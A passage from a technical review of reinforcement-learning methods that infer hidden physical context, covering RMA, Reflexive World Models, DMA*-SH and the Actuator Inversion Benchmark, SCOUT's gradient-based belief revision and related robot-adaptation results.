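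Later methods follow both approaches. *Beyond Robustness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune the policy and the estimator together for a four-legged robot carrying unknown loads. *RAIL* (2026) restricts the policy that trains with privileged information to what the deployed robot can recover from its own observations.

### What a summary has to keep

Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, formalize the difference between a summary that identifies the context and one that is good enough for control. Let C be the context, O a window of transitions and Z the code that an encoder computes from O. The mutual information I(C; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about C. An encoder is observation sufficient if

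I(C; Z) = I(C; O)

which means that the code keeps everything the window reveals about the context.

Control sufficiency concerns reward. An encoder is weakly control sufficient if some policy that sees only the state and Z earns as much on average as the best policy that sees C. It is strongly control sufficient if

Q*_Z(s, a, z) = Q*(s, a, c)

for every context c that can produce the code z. Here Q* is the highest expected total reward after taking action a in state s, given the context, and Q*_Z is the same quantity given only the code. Strong sufficiency therefore allows an encoder to merge two contexts only if every action is worth the same in both.

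A code that keeps all the information in the observation window is not always enough for control. Gu and colleagues construct a game with two equally likely contexts and two actions, where the right action for the context gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives −1. The agent first sees a signal that indicates the correct context 80% of the time. A code that stores this signal is observation sufficient, but the best policy using it averages a reward of only 0.6, compared with 1 if it knew the context. A-RMA's fine-tuning helps the policy act as well as it can on an uncertain estimate. It has the same kind of limit when the history does not determine the latent, because fine-tuning cannot add the missing information.

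Gu and colleagues also state that every strongly control-sufficient encoder is observation sufficient. Their proof assumes that for any two different contexts, some action has a different value in each, which is not true in general. Suppose the cart carries a small flag, and the context is the direction the wind blows it. The flag's position is part of the state but affects neither the cart nor the reward. A code that omits the wind direction loses information about the context, but the wind direction doesn't change the value of any action. An encoder like RMA's can therefore discard even identifiable information if it makes no difference to the task.

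Their framework is still useful for locating where information about the context is lost. If τ is the whole episode, then

I(C; τ) − I(C; Z) = [I(C; τ) − I(C; O)] + [I(C; O) − I(C; Z)]

The first bracket is the information lost because the window is too short. The second is the information the encoder discards, which is the only part of the loss a better encoder can reduce.

Gu and colleagues built the BCPO algorithm on these ideas. It trains an encoder to separate contexts while discarding other details of the history. BCPO had the highest average return on three of six simulated tasks with varying masses (half cheetah, ant and humanoid). On the hopper, its return was 1,234, compared with 1,477 for a policy that simply received the last 10 steps. A baseline that they attribute to RMA failed on every task, but it estimates physical parameters instead of a latent, so this was not a test of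 RMA.

### Making the world match the model

An agent can also correct for changed physics without summarizing it. Brito and McNamee (2025), in *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation*, do this with a method called Reflexive World Models (RWM). They first train a policy π₀ and a world model F under normal conditions, then freeze both. If x is an encoding of the robot's current state, the model predicts the next one:

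x̂′ = F(x, π₀(x))

This prediction is the reference, the state the robot would reach if nothing had changed. A second network, π_c, adds a correction, so the robot's action is π₀(x) + π_c(x). After each step, RWM compares the actual next state x′ with x̂′ and adjusts the weights of π_c to reduce ‖x′ − x̂′‖². RWM thus uses the prediction error to correct the robot's actions, rather than to correct the predictions as world-model training normally does.

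Suppose the world model was trained on a cart with g/m = 1.0, and the ratio then falls to 0.8. For a push of 1, the model predicts a velocity change of 0.10 m/s, but the cart gains only 0.08 m/s. RWM increases the push to 1.25, which produces the predicted change of 0.10 m/s. It never computes the ratio, and it makes the same correction whether the motor has weakened or the cart has become heavier.

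Brito and McNamee tested RWM on a simulated two-legged walker whose motor strengths drifted continuously. RWM takes its policy and world model from TD-MPC2, a model-based learning agent. It earned an average reward of 361, compared with 312 for TD-MPC2 and 233 for the original policy without adaptation. Even when they trained the other two agents on the same kind of motor changes in advance, RWM did better while the changes were active, with a median normalized reward of 0.60 against 0.36 for TD-MPC2, but TD-MPC2 did better when the motors were normal. In the tests with sudden changes, each change lasted at least 10,000 steps, so RWM had much longer to adjust than RMA, whose simulated physics changed about every 100 steps.

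All these tests were in simulation and changed only the motors. Brito and McNamee also derive a bound in which the tracking error is multiplied by γ = 1 − ηα² + ηL² at each step. Here η is a step size, and α and L are lower and upper bounds on how strongly an action affects the model's prediction. Since α cannot be larger than L, γ is at least 1, so the derivation does not show that the error shrinks.

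RWM also relies on the old world model for the direction of each correction. If the cart moves more slowly than predicted, RWM pushes harder, because under the old model a harder push would speed the cart up. This works when a motor loses or gains up to half its strength, the range used for sudden changes in the experiments. If the motor is wired backwards, pushing harder moves the cart further from the prediction, which makes RWM push even harder.

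## Learning context from prediction: actuators that reverse

If a motor may be wired in either direction, the policy has to infer which. A single push is usually enough to tell, but a policy that acts on the wrong inference does worse than one that guesses.

### One state, two opposite actions

Suppose the cart is moving too slowly. Pushing forward gives a total reward of 10 if the motor is wired normally and 2 if it is reversed. Pushing backward gives 2 on the normal cart and 10 on the reversed one. A policy that sees only the velocity cannot tell the two carts apart, so it must push forward with the same probability p on both. Compared with the best action for each cart, it loses an average of 8·(1 − p) on the normal one and 8·p on the reversed one. At p = 0.5 it loses 4 on both, and any other p makes the loss larger on one of them.

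Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, prove the general result and call the problem task aliasing. Let Q₁ and Q₂ give the expected total reward of an action in two environments that share a state s. If

Q₁(s, a₁) − Q₁(s, a₂) ≥ δ and Q₂(s, a₂) − Q₂(s, a₁) ≥ δ

then any policy that chooses its action from the state alone loses at least δ/2 at s in one of the two environments. In the example, δ is 8. More data does not shrink this loss. Further training could teach the agent all four values exactly, but its policy would still have to respond to s in the same way in both environments.

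Adding a context latent to the policy's input removes the loss only if the latent is right. On the cart, a policy that acts on its latent loses 8 whenever the latent indicates the wrong wiring. It therefore loses 0.8 on average if the latent is wrong 10% of the time, and a latent that is wrong half the time is no better than guessing.

Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, extend the argument to whole episodes. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns with normal wiring, and let −π be the same policy with every action negated. On the reversed machine, π has the effect that −π has on the normal one, so the average reward of π over the two wirings is

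½ · [J(π) + J(−π)]

Reversing the actuators turns a policy π into −π, which usually drives away from the goal if π drives toward it. A policy that earns a return of 80 with normal wiring and 0 with reversed wiring averages 40 if both are equally likely. Domain randomization cannot do much better unless some policy works well with both wirings.

### Prediction as a training signal

RMA's encoder learns from physical parameters that only a simulator can supply. An encoder can also learn without such labels if its latent has to help a model predict the next state. In the basic version that Benad and colleagues call dynamic model alignment (DMA), an encoder g reads a window τ of recent transitions and outputs a latent z = g(τ). A dynamics model f receives z along with the current state and action, and training adjusts both networks to minimize

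‖f(s, a, z) − (s′ − s)‖²

The window contains only earlier transitions, so the encoder cannot pass the answer to the model. It can improve the prediction only by storing something that carries over between transitions, such as the wiring.

On the cart with u = 1, the velocity rises by 0.10 m/s per step with normal wiring and falls by 0.10 m/s with reversed wiring. If both are equally common, a model without information about the wiring minimizes its mean squared error by predicting no change. That error is 0.0125 (m/s)², of which 0.0025 is noise. A latent that indicates the wiring removes the other 0.01. A latent that distinguishes a ratio g/m of 1.0 from one of 1.2 removes only 0.0001, so learning the wiring reduces the error 100 times as much.

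### Earlier context encoders

Two earlier methods, PEARL (Rakelly and colleagues, 2019) and VariBAD (Zintgraf and colleagues, 2020), represent the context as a probability distribution over a latent task variable, z. In PEARL, each transition contributes a normal distribution over z. The encoder multiplies these distributions, so the order of the transitions does not matter and the estimate narrows as they accumulate. It learns from the errors of the value function, which estimates future reward. Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL mainly on tasks that differed in rewards. VariBAD learns a latent from which a decoder can reconstruct the agent's experience. It adapts within the first episode, whereas PEARL collects experience over several.

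Also in 2020, Lee and colleagues introduced the context-aware dynamics model. Its latent is a plain vector instead of a probability distribution, and they train this vector to help predict both the next state and the previous one.

A distribution can still be useful early on, when the agent knows little. Han and Feng combine a PEARL-style encoder with a policy that begins cautiously. The policy first evaluates an action's cost using the worst fraction of the predicted outcomes, then includes more of the better ones as transitions from the new environment accumulate. On a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 10, this policy's average cost in unfamiliar environments was 8.9, compared with 35.9 for a policy trained with domain randomization. Its average reward was also lower, 50 compared with 83. When Han and Feng removed the initial caution, the cost at first exceeded the limit, then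 fell as the latent estimate improved.

### Adding an encoder to Dreamer

DreamerV3, the successor to the agent that PrivilegedDreamer builds on, learns a world model with a recurrent state that has to hold everything the model remembers about an episode, from an object's recent motion to the strength of gravity. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) argue that information about the context can get lost because it shares this limited space with everything else. Their system, DALI, adds a separate encoder that reads a short window of observations and actions and learns by predicting the next observation. DALI feeds the resulting latent, a vector of eight numbers, into the world model along with each observation.

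They prove that a short window can capture nearly all the information about the context if distant observations are almost independent and the policy explores enough to make contexts distinguishable. For typical control tasks, they estimate that the window needs to be about 64 steps, compared with episodes of 1,000.

The tests used two simulated tasks. In one, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, with varying gravity and string length. In the other, it controls a two-legged walker, with varying gravity and motor strength. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² in training, and tests outside that range used values as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6 m/s².

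With both context variables outside their training ranges, DALI's best version scored 0.37 on the ball task with direct measurements and 0.27 with camera images, 88% and 96% higher than DreamerV3 with domain randomization. But every method scored above 0.9 within the training range, so DALI lost most of its performance. The advantage varied between training runs, and a randomly chosen DALI run beat a randomly chosen baseline run in somewhat more than 60% of comparisons. On the walker, the gain with direct measurements was 4%.

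DALI even outscored versions of Dreamer that received the true gravity and string length. The better of these scored 0.28 from measurements and 0.24 from images. Röder and colleagues suggest that these versions had overfitted to the values used in training. For the walker with camera images, Dreamer with the true context scored 0.78, slightly above DALI's 0.76.

To find out what the latent contained, Röder and colleagues shifted one of its entries by one standard deviation and used the world model to predict a swing with no action. In the prediction, the ball accelerated faster and the string looked shorter. They conclude that this entry encodes gravity and string length together. That would make sense for a pendulum, because the period of a small swing depends only on the ratio of length to gravity.

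None of these contexts reverses the effect of an action, though. Slightly stronger gravity requires a slightly different swing, so a policy can adjust gradually as the latent changes.

### Appending and multiplying

The usual way to give a policy a latent is to append it to the state. For the cart, let e be the shortfall in velocity and let z be +1 for normal wiring and −1 for reversed wiring. The feedback rule that works for both is

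u = 5·z·e

This rule multiplies the context by the state. A standard network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, is piecewise linear in its inputs. Benad and colleagues prove that such a network cannot compute the product exactly if both z and e vary continuously.

The proof does not cover a switch whose value the policy knows exactly. If z is exactly ±1 and the shortfall is never more than 1 m/s in either direction, the same rule is

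u = 5·(|e + z| − 1)

which needs only two ReLU units. The difficulty arises when z is an estimate. If the encoder outputs 0.9 instead of 1 and the shortfall is 0.05 m/s, the correct push is 0.25. The product gives 0.225, but the version with two units gives −0.25, a push in the wrong direction. A larger network could avoid this by rounding z to ±1 first. Appending the latent therefore does not rule out a good policy, but it can make one harder to learn.

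Benad and colleagues' system, DMA*-SH, builds multiplication into the network. A hypernetwork, meaning a network that outputs the weights of another, turns z into the weights of a small adapter. If x is the vector of 256 features computed by the earlier layers, the adapter changes it to

x̃ = x + W_up · ReLU(W_down · x)

W_down reduces the features to 32 numbers and W_up expands them again. Both matrices depend on the context z, so z multiplies the features. The adapter can add zero when the wiring is normal and, when it is reversed, add −2 times the features that set the direction of the push, which flips their sign.

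The dynamics model, the policy and the value function each contain an adapter, and the three adapters share weights. This sharing is plausible because a reversed motor requires a similar change in each network. The dynamics model has to negate the effect of a push, and the policy has to negate the push itself. Each network also has its own layers before and after the adapter, which can learn to use the shared change.

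Only the prediction error trains the encoder and the hypernetwork. The policy and value function learn to use the adapter weights but cannot change them. Benad and colleagues argue that reward is misleading early on, when a wrong guess about the wiring can ruin an episode, whereas every transition provides a prediction error. When they let the policy's training signal change the shared hypernetwork, returns fell to almost zero on the tested tasks with incompatible contexts. Giving each of the three networks its own hypernetwork also reduced performance.

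### Two wirings and one bell curve

PEARL and VariBAD train the encoder with a penalty, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that keeps the latent's distribution close to a standard normal. This discourages the encoder from storing details it doesn't need. But a standard normal is most concentrated around zero, and for a two-way switch, zero represents neither setting.

Suppose the encoder places the two wirings at +2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A latent drawn from either distribution has the wrong sign about 2% of the time, and the penalty is 2 nats. Moving the centres to +0.5 and −0.5 cuts the penalty to 0.125 nats but raises the error rate to 31%. The training signal from prediction or reward pushes the centres apart, so the result depends on the penalty's weight.

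In Benad and colleagues' tests, VariBAD performed comparably to their methods on a task with varying mass and friction but struggled when the motors could reverse. VariBAD also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from most of the other methods, so the penalty may not be the only cause. The results for a version of PEARL that they retrained with a dynamics model support their argument less. On held-out contexts of tasks with incompatible settings, it scored 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the plain DMA encoder, which has no such penalty. The benefit of a more stable latent may have outweighed the harm from blurring the switch.

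### Masking and normalization

A hypernetwork can turn a small error in the latent z into a large change in the adapter's weights, so z has to be steady. The asterisk in DMA*-SH stands for two measures that keep it steady.

One is random masking. The encoder reads a random fifth of the transitions in its window, about 25 out of 128 in most tasks. During training, a transition's state, action and change of state each have a 40% chance of being replaced by zeros. To recognize a reversed motor, the encoder needs an action and its effect together, and both survive in about nine of the 25 transitions. It therefore has to combine evidence from across the window.

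The other measure is normalization at both ends of the encoder. After a first linear layer, each transition becomes a vector x of N numbers, which the encoder rescales to

N·x / Σ|xᵢ|

The vectors (1, −3) and (10, −30) both become (0.5, −1.5), so an unusually large reading cannot dominate through its size. An LSTM then reads the sequence and produces eight numbers, which a softmax function converts into two groups of four positive numbers, with each group adding up to 1. This keeps the latent within fixed bounds however unfamiliar the motion is.

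The second step also prevents the latents for the two wirings from pointing in opposite directions, because none of their entries can be negative. On a task with a reversible point mass, the plain encoder's average latents for the two wirings were nearly opposite. Normalization made them almost perpendicular, yet the normalized version performed much better. The latents for the two wirings need to be distinct and steady, but they do not have to be opposite.

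### The Actuator Inversion Benchmark

To test these ideas, Benad and colleagues built the Actuator Inversion Benchmark. Most of its tasks pair a physical quantity, such as mass or arm length, with a hidden switch. In some tasks the switch reverses every action, and in others it swaps two control channels, so that a command for the shoulder moves the wrist. Another task has no switch but a state that changes at the rate

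c₁·a + c₂·a²

where a is the action. For small actions, the correct direction flips when c₁ crosses zero. The benchmark also includes tasks that vary only quantities such as gravity, friction and motor strength, where one policy can do reasonably well in every context.

A set of contexts is non-overlapping if, for some ε > 0, every policy without context falls at least ε short of the best normalized return in at least one of them. Benad and colleagues assigned the labels based on the type of change and how policies without context performed, but did not prove that each task meets the definition.

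Each agent trained in 20 contexts and faced 20 new ones within the training range and 20 outside it. The held-out contexts outside the range gave these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Source of context | Non-overlapping tasks | Overlapping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | none | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Amago | recurrent memory | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| DMA | encoder | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| PEARL with dynamics model | probabilistic encoder | 0.65 | 0.60 |
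| Concat | true values, appended to state | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Decision Adapter | true values, through hypernetworks | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| DMA* | encoder with masking and normalization | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| DMA*-SH | same, with shared hypernetwork | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Across all tasks, DMA*-SH scored 58.1% higher than domain randomization and 11.5% higher than Concat. The paper's first version reported gains of 111.8% and 16.1%. On the non-overlapping tasks alone, the gains are now 97.3% and 14.1%.

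Domain randomization did worse than task aliasing alone would explain. On the reversible point mass, it scored 17 out of 100 in the training contexts, while DMA*-SH scored 78. If the two wirings were equally common, a policy that matched DMA*-SH with one wiring and scored zero with the other would have averaged 39. The contradictory experience probably kept the policy from learning to control either version well.

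Amago, like OpenAI's hand policy, has a memory but no encoder trained by prediction. It scored 0.63, which confirms that a policy can overcome task aliasing by remembering what its actions did, although Amago also used many more parameters than the other methods.

The hypernetwork accounts for less of the improvement than its place in the design suggests. On the non-overlapping tasks, masking and normalization raised the score from 0.61 to 0.68, and adding the shared hypernetwork raised it to 0.73. On the held-out point-mass contexts, the same changes raised the score from 42 to 70 and then to 71, so nearly all the gain there came from masking and normalization, which made the latent steadier.

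The held-out contexts also don't test new kinds of reversal. They contain new masses, lengths and other physical values, but wherever there is a switch, it has the same two settings as in training, so the encoder only has to recognize those settings on an unfamiliar body. The switch reverses all of a robot's motors at once, so a robot with only one motor reversed would be a different problem.

### What the latent leaves out

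DMA*-SH outscored policies that received the true context, although its latent contained less information about that context than those of DMA and DMA*. Benad and colleagues explain this by splitting the variance of the latent into three parts:

- noise between windows from the same context
- variation caused by the physical quantity, such as mass, within each wiring
- the separation between the average latents for the two wirings

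They show that, under certain conditions, the variance of the policy's training signal is at most a constant plus a multiple of the total. An encoder that ignores mass therefore gives the policy a steadier training signal, and a policy that never receives the mass cannot overfit to the masses it trained with. The bound cannot be the whole explanation, because it also falls when the encodings of the two wirings move closer together, and it is lowest for an encoder whose output never changes.

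Measurements during training fit the explanation better. The latents came to encode the wiring early and the physical quantity more slowly, as the relative sizes of the prediction errors on the cart would suggest. On the point mass, performance peaked as soon as the latent reliably indicated the wiring. On an arm reaching for a small target, performance kept improving as the latent gained information about the arm's length, which affects how far each joint has to turn.

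An encoder trained by prediction can learn things the policy does not need. In the earlier example of a cart with a flag, the flag's position is part of the state, so the encoder has a reason to learn the wind direction even though no push depends on it. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) argued for a different approach in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They train the encoder jointly with the policy, so that the latent captures what the current behaviour needs instead of everything that helps to predict the next state.

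Benad and colleagues saw near-zero returns when the policy could alter the hypernetwork. The cause seems to be that this changed weights that the dynamics model and value function also use, since letting the policy's training signal through had only a modest effect in DMA*, which has no shared hypernetwork. The near-zero returns therefore do not show that reward is a bad guide to context.

A latent tied to behaviour can leave out information that the policy needs when the behaviour changes. If a cart has only driven slowly, its encoder has had little training signal for representing drag, and the policy will lack that information when the cart has to drive fast.

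## Revising a belief after a failed attempt: SCOUT

The encoder in DMA*-SH uses prediction errors only in training. In deployment, it turns recent transitions into a latent in a single pass, and nothing corrects that latent if it predicts the next outcome badly. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method for robot arms that keeps using these errors after deployment. It is meant for objects whose physics a camera cannot reveal, such as a bar with a weight hidden inside. SCOUT stores what the robot has inferred about the object in a latent called the belief. After a failed attempt, it revises the belief to fit what happened, which changes the robot's next action.

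### What a tilt reveals

Suppose the robot grips a 40 cm bar in the middle and lifts it, and the right end drops. The centre of mass must be to the right of the grip, and a steep tilt suggests that it is far to the right. The robot should therefore grip further right next time. If it learned only that the attempt had failed, it would have no reason to move its grip right rather than left. A penalty proportional to the tilt would not help it choose either, because the penalty would be the same for an equal tilt to the left.

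Suppose the centre of mass is equally likely to be anywhere within 18 cm of the middle, and a grip works if it is within 2 cm of the centre of mass. A failed grip at the middle rules out only 4 of the 36 cm by itself. The direction of the tilt rules out another 16 cm.

General-purpose AI models have a similar problem when they control robots. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 40 simulated tasks with hidden traps, such as a transparent lid on a box. When the models learned only that an attempt had failed, they repeated the same choice. They could usually carry out the right action once they knew the hidden cause. Revealing it raised the success rate from 43% to 93% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 29% to 71% for GPT-6 Astra.

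### The inner and outer loops

SCOUT's policy and its dynamics model both receive the belief q. The policy also receives a point cloud, a set of points in space measured by a depth camera, and outputs a probability distribution over actions, such as where to grip. The dynamics model f predicts a 64-number summary of an action's outcome rather than the whole new point cloud. A third network, the outcome encoder E, computes this summary from the real outcome.

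The inner loop revises the belief. After T attempts, each with an observation oₜ, an action aₜ and an outcome oₜ₊₁, the prediction error is

L(q) = (1/T) · Σ ‖f(q, aₜ, oₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖²

SCOUT starts from a learned initial belief q₀ and takes a few steps of gradient descent:

q ← q − α·∇L(q)

where α is the step size. The weights of all three networks stay fixed, so the robot cannot forget what it learned in training.

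A belief that predicts outcomes better does not automatically lead to better actions, so the outer loop trains the networks to represent objects in a way that makes correcting a prediction also correct the action. For each training example, SCOUT runs the inner loop on a history of attempts with one object, then gives the revised belief to the policy. The outer loss is the negative log-probability that the policy assigns to the correct action for that object. Training differentiates this loss through the inner loop's steps and adjusts the three networks and q₀.

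### Why the encoder can collapse

The inner loop has a useless solution. If the outcome encoder gives the same output for every outcome, the dynamics model can predict that constant perfectly. The error and its gradient are then zero, so the belief stays at q₀.

The outer loss prevents this collapse on tasks where the policy needs the belief to choose correctly, because with a constant encoder the policy could only guess. But Li and colleagues also trained SCOUT on doors that can open in four ways, and some of the training examples show a door that is already partly open. In those examples, the observation shows how the door opens, so the policy doesn't need the belief and the outer loss doesn't push the encoder to distinguish outcomes.

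For the doors, Li and colleagues therefore added a decoder that has to reconstruct the movement of every point on the door from the encoder's output, which is impossible if that output is constant. SCOUT opened 97% of doors within 20 steps with the decoder and 73% without it. Without the decoder, the average distance between the encoder's outputs for 120 different outcomes was 644 times smaller.

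### Imitation instead of reward

SCOUT's policy learns by imitation, without a reward. The simulator has access to the hidden property and supplies the correct action. The inference problem is still the same as in reinforcement learning, because the robot has to infer a hidden context from the effects of its actions. The inner loss contains neither a reward nor a correct action, so the robot can minimize it regardless of how its policy was trained.

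In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020) had already used this kind of update with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Their method, MIER, adjusts a context vector by gradient descent on the error of a model that predicts next states and rewards. They tested it on a half cheetah with three of its six joints reversed, a case that the Actuator Inversion Benchmark leaves out. The reversed joints always included the last one in the tests, but never in training. Adjusting the context alone worked substantially better than PEARL on this task, but about as well as PEARL on a similar task with the ant.

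Mendonca and colleagues warn that in an unfamiliar environment, the adjusted context may be unlike any the policy received in training. The model may then predict well while the policy acts badly. Unlike SCOUT, MIER can continue to train the policy on transitions that the adjusted model generates, which improved its results on both robots.

Adjusting only a small context vector is an even older idea. *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2018) does this by gradient descent on the task error or, in reinforcement learning, gradient ascent on the reward. It therefore needs labels or rewards in deployment, while SCOUT needs only observations of what happened.

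### Attempts needed on five tasks

The main tests use five simulated tasks from *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (Ko, Chan and colleagues, 2025). In one, the robot pushes a bar with an unknown centre of mass, and in another it picks one up. In the third, it must slide a brick up a slope with unknown friction and let go so that the brick stops on a target band. The last two involve a box lid that either lifts or slides and a tap that turns one way or the other.

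Ko and colleagues built the suite for their own method, ISE, which they have since renamed RELIC. The method generates a video of the task being completed and converts the video into robot movements. After a failed attempt, it fits a latent to the recording, generates new videos and chooses one that differs from the plans that failed.

Li and colleagues report the average number of attempts needed over 400 runs of each task:

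| Method | Slide brick | Push bar | Pick up bar | Open box | Turn tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 10.24 | 11.26 | 9.79 | 2.59 | 4.54 |
| ISE | 7.69 | 5.26 | 4.84 | 2.25 | 2.39 |
| SCOUT's policy design, no adaptation | 6.39 | 7.95 | 4.96 | 2.41 | 2.22 |
| PEARL-style encoder | 5.03 | 4.51 | 4.89 | 2.24 | 1.54 |
| History-conditioned policy | 3.92 | 4.65 | 3.36 | 1.87 | 1.61 |
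| SCOUT | 3.37 | 4.14 | 2.83 | 1.83 | 1.54 |

SCOUT has little room to improve on the two-way tasks. A robot that guesses right half the time and switches after a failure needs 1.5 attempts on average, and SCOUT needs 1.54 for the tap.

SCOUT's lead over ISE comes from its policy design as well as from revising a belief. On the brick task, SCOUT needed fewer attempts than ISE even without adaptation.

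The history-conditioned policy is a closer comparison because it has the same policy design as SCOUT and receives the same record of past attempts. It uses an encoder to summarize that record in one pass, whereas SCOUT revises its belief by gradient descent. Comparing the two therefore separates the benefit of gradient descent from the benefit of having a history. On the three tasks with a continuous hidden property, gradient descent saves about half an attempt, a statistically significant difference. Access to the history accounts for at least three quarters of SCOUT's improvement over the policy without adaptation.

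Even this comparison changes two things at once, because the history encoder also has no dynamics model and never learns to predict outcomes. An encoder trained by prediction, like DMA's, might close part of the gap.

The gap was much wider on the doors, where the history-conditioned policy succeeded 68% of the time and SCOUT 97%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the longer histories, of up to 20 steps, that the encoder has to summarize at once. SCOUT's success rate dropped to 83% when it took one gradient step instead of five.

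SCOUT also adapts less well to values missing from its training data. Li and colleagues divided each continuous range into five segments and trained on the first, third and fifth. For picking up the bar, SCOUT needed an average of 2.25 attempts in those segments and 4.56 in the other two. The latter is only slightly fewer than the 4.96 attempts needed by the policy without adaptation, which had trained on the full range. With the brick, SCOUT needed about as many attempts in the held-out segments as in the training segments (3.36 against 3.14).

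### Reading the centre of mass from the belief

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the centre of mass from the belief at the successful attempt. On held-out runs, R² was 0.982 for picking up the bar and 0.965 for pushing it. SCOUT never received the centre of mass as a label, but the correct action in both tasks is to grip or push at that point, so imitation learning trains the belief to encode it. The probes also covered only runs that succeeded after at least one failure, which leaves out runs where the belief never led to the right action.

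The information comes from the interaction. Ko and colleagues trained linear probes on features from a general-purpose image network. For the same two tasks, the probes' R² was about zero with an image taken before contact, and 0.82 and 0.77 with a recording of one interaction.

Another test shows that SCOUT's policy uses the belief, which a probe can't establish because it can read a quantity that the model does not use. Li and colleagues revised the belief after three failures with one door, then gave it to the policy for a different door that opened the same way. With this belief, 91% of the policy's 100 most heavily weighted candidate actions matched the way the second door opened, compared with 26% with the initial belief and 89% with a belief revised on the second door itself.

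Li and colleagues also tested SCOUT on a real robot without real-world training, using a long box with a heavy object hidden at the left, middle or right. A linear probe estimated the box's centre of mass from the belief at the first, middle and last attempts of each run. The first estimate was always the same because every run starts from the same belief, q₀. Later estimates separated and moved toward the true positions. Over 30 runs per method, the robot needed an average of 2.2 attempts to pick up the box with SCOUT and 3.3 without adaptation. Pushing the box took an average of 2.9 attempts with SCOUT and 5.6 without adaptation. They did not test the history-conditioned policy on the real robot.

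### Updating the estimate during the task

SCOUT revises its belief only after an attempt ends. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro, November 2026) presents a method that updates its belief at every control step, about eight times a second on a real robot. The robot learns from people who operate it remotely. If a bar tilts, the operator sets it down and grips it elsewhere, so the demonstrations include the correction as well as the task.

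SCOUT learns a single number d for each training object, together with a dynamics model. The model predicts features of future camera images and, when the robot pushes a box, the forces at the robot's wrist. The demonstrations are labelled with each object's identity but not its physical properties. SCOUT then trains a policy to imitate the operator given the object's value of d. During a task, it starts d at the value for an evenly weighted object and updates it by gradient descent on the prediction error, keeping all the network weights fixed.

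The robot successfully placed a soft pouch inside a frame in 66.7% of 27 trials, compared with 40.7% for an ordinary imitation policy. When pushing a box, it initially did about as well as the ordinary policy (50% against 48%). Kajitsuka and colleagues then retrained the dynamics model on recordings of the robot's runs, including failures, and success rose to 65% without any change to the policy.

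Slow or wrong estimates of d caused failures. When the pouch tilted, d sometimes stayed near its starting value, and the robot tried to insert the tilted pouch without setting it down. The ordinary policy never did this. The policy that uses d may have failed this way because it was trained only on the final values of d, not on the intermediate values that occur during a task. RMA's policy on Cassie had the same weakness, whereas SCOUT trains its policy on the beliefs that the inner loop produces.

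The method also had difficulty with new objects. In a simulated lifting task, it succeeded in more than 90% of trials when the object's centre of mass had appeared in the demonstrations, but in only about 30% when it had not. The ordinary policy succeeded in 86% and 22% of trials, respectively. Giving that policy a longer history lowered its success rate on unfamiliar objects to 7%.

### Updates when nothing has changed

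Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, object that gradient updates include no estimate of how reliable they are. Suppose noise makes an unchanged cart with g/m = 1.0 gain 0.15 m/s at u = 1 instead of the expected 0.10. If gradient descent fits this one observation exactly, it moves the estimate to 1.5. A Bayesian agent with a prior mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 moves it only to 1.02, because it accounts for the noise.

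In tests on a simulated arm, a fixed policy succeeded 95.0% of the time when the physics had not changed. Adding GrBAL, which updates a dynamics model by gradient descent, reduced this to 81.3%. RoboAda weighs three hypotheses by how well each predicts the robot's latest movements: nothing has changed, the robot scales or shifts every command, or its response depends on its state, such as whether it is carrying something. With RoboAda, the success rate stayed at 95.0% under unchanged physics and was 69.6% under changed physics, compared with 52.3% for GrBAL.

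Zhang and colleagues did not test SCOUT. One of the gradient-based methods they tested also stayed at 95.0%. On the bar tasks, SCOUT revises its belief only after a failure, so it has fewer chances to react to noise.

### The cost of mistakes

SCOUT takes about 0.05 seconds to compute five gradient steps on the doors, but failed attempts take far longer. Ko and colleagues measured about 25 seconds for each failed attempt to push the bar, so at SCOUT's average of 4.14 attempts, the robot would spend nearly 80 seconds on failed attempts. Some failures also make another attempt impossible, such as when a robot drops and breaks a glass, even though it may learn where the glass's centre of mass was.

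The training data must also include mistakes, because the inner loop has to learn from the outcomes of wrong actions. Li and colleagues therefore mix random actions with correct ones in the training histories. Of the 14,270 recordings that Ko and colleagues made for the five tasks, only 670 show a success. Collecting that many failures is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot it would be slow and could damage the robot.

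Leaving mistakes out of the training data may limit what a robot learns about recovery. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned four robot policies on successful runs only, then tested them on new variants of the same tasks. The best policy solved 23% of these variants within three attempts. The researchers did not train a version on failures for comparison.

In both ISE and SCOUT, every attempt aims to complete the task. The robot never moves just to gather information, so it learns only what those attempts happen to reveal.

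## When actions hide the difference: Borkar and Varaiya's controller

An agent that only pursues its task chooses actions based on its current estimate of the dynamics, and those actions determine what it can learn next. A wrong estimate can therefore lead to actions whose outcomes never contradict it. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, proved what the estimate converges to in this loop.

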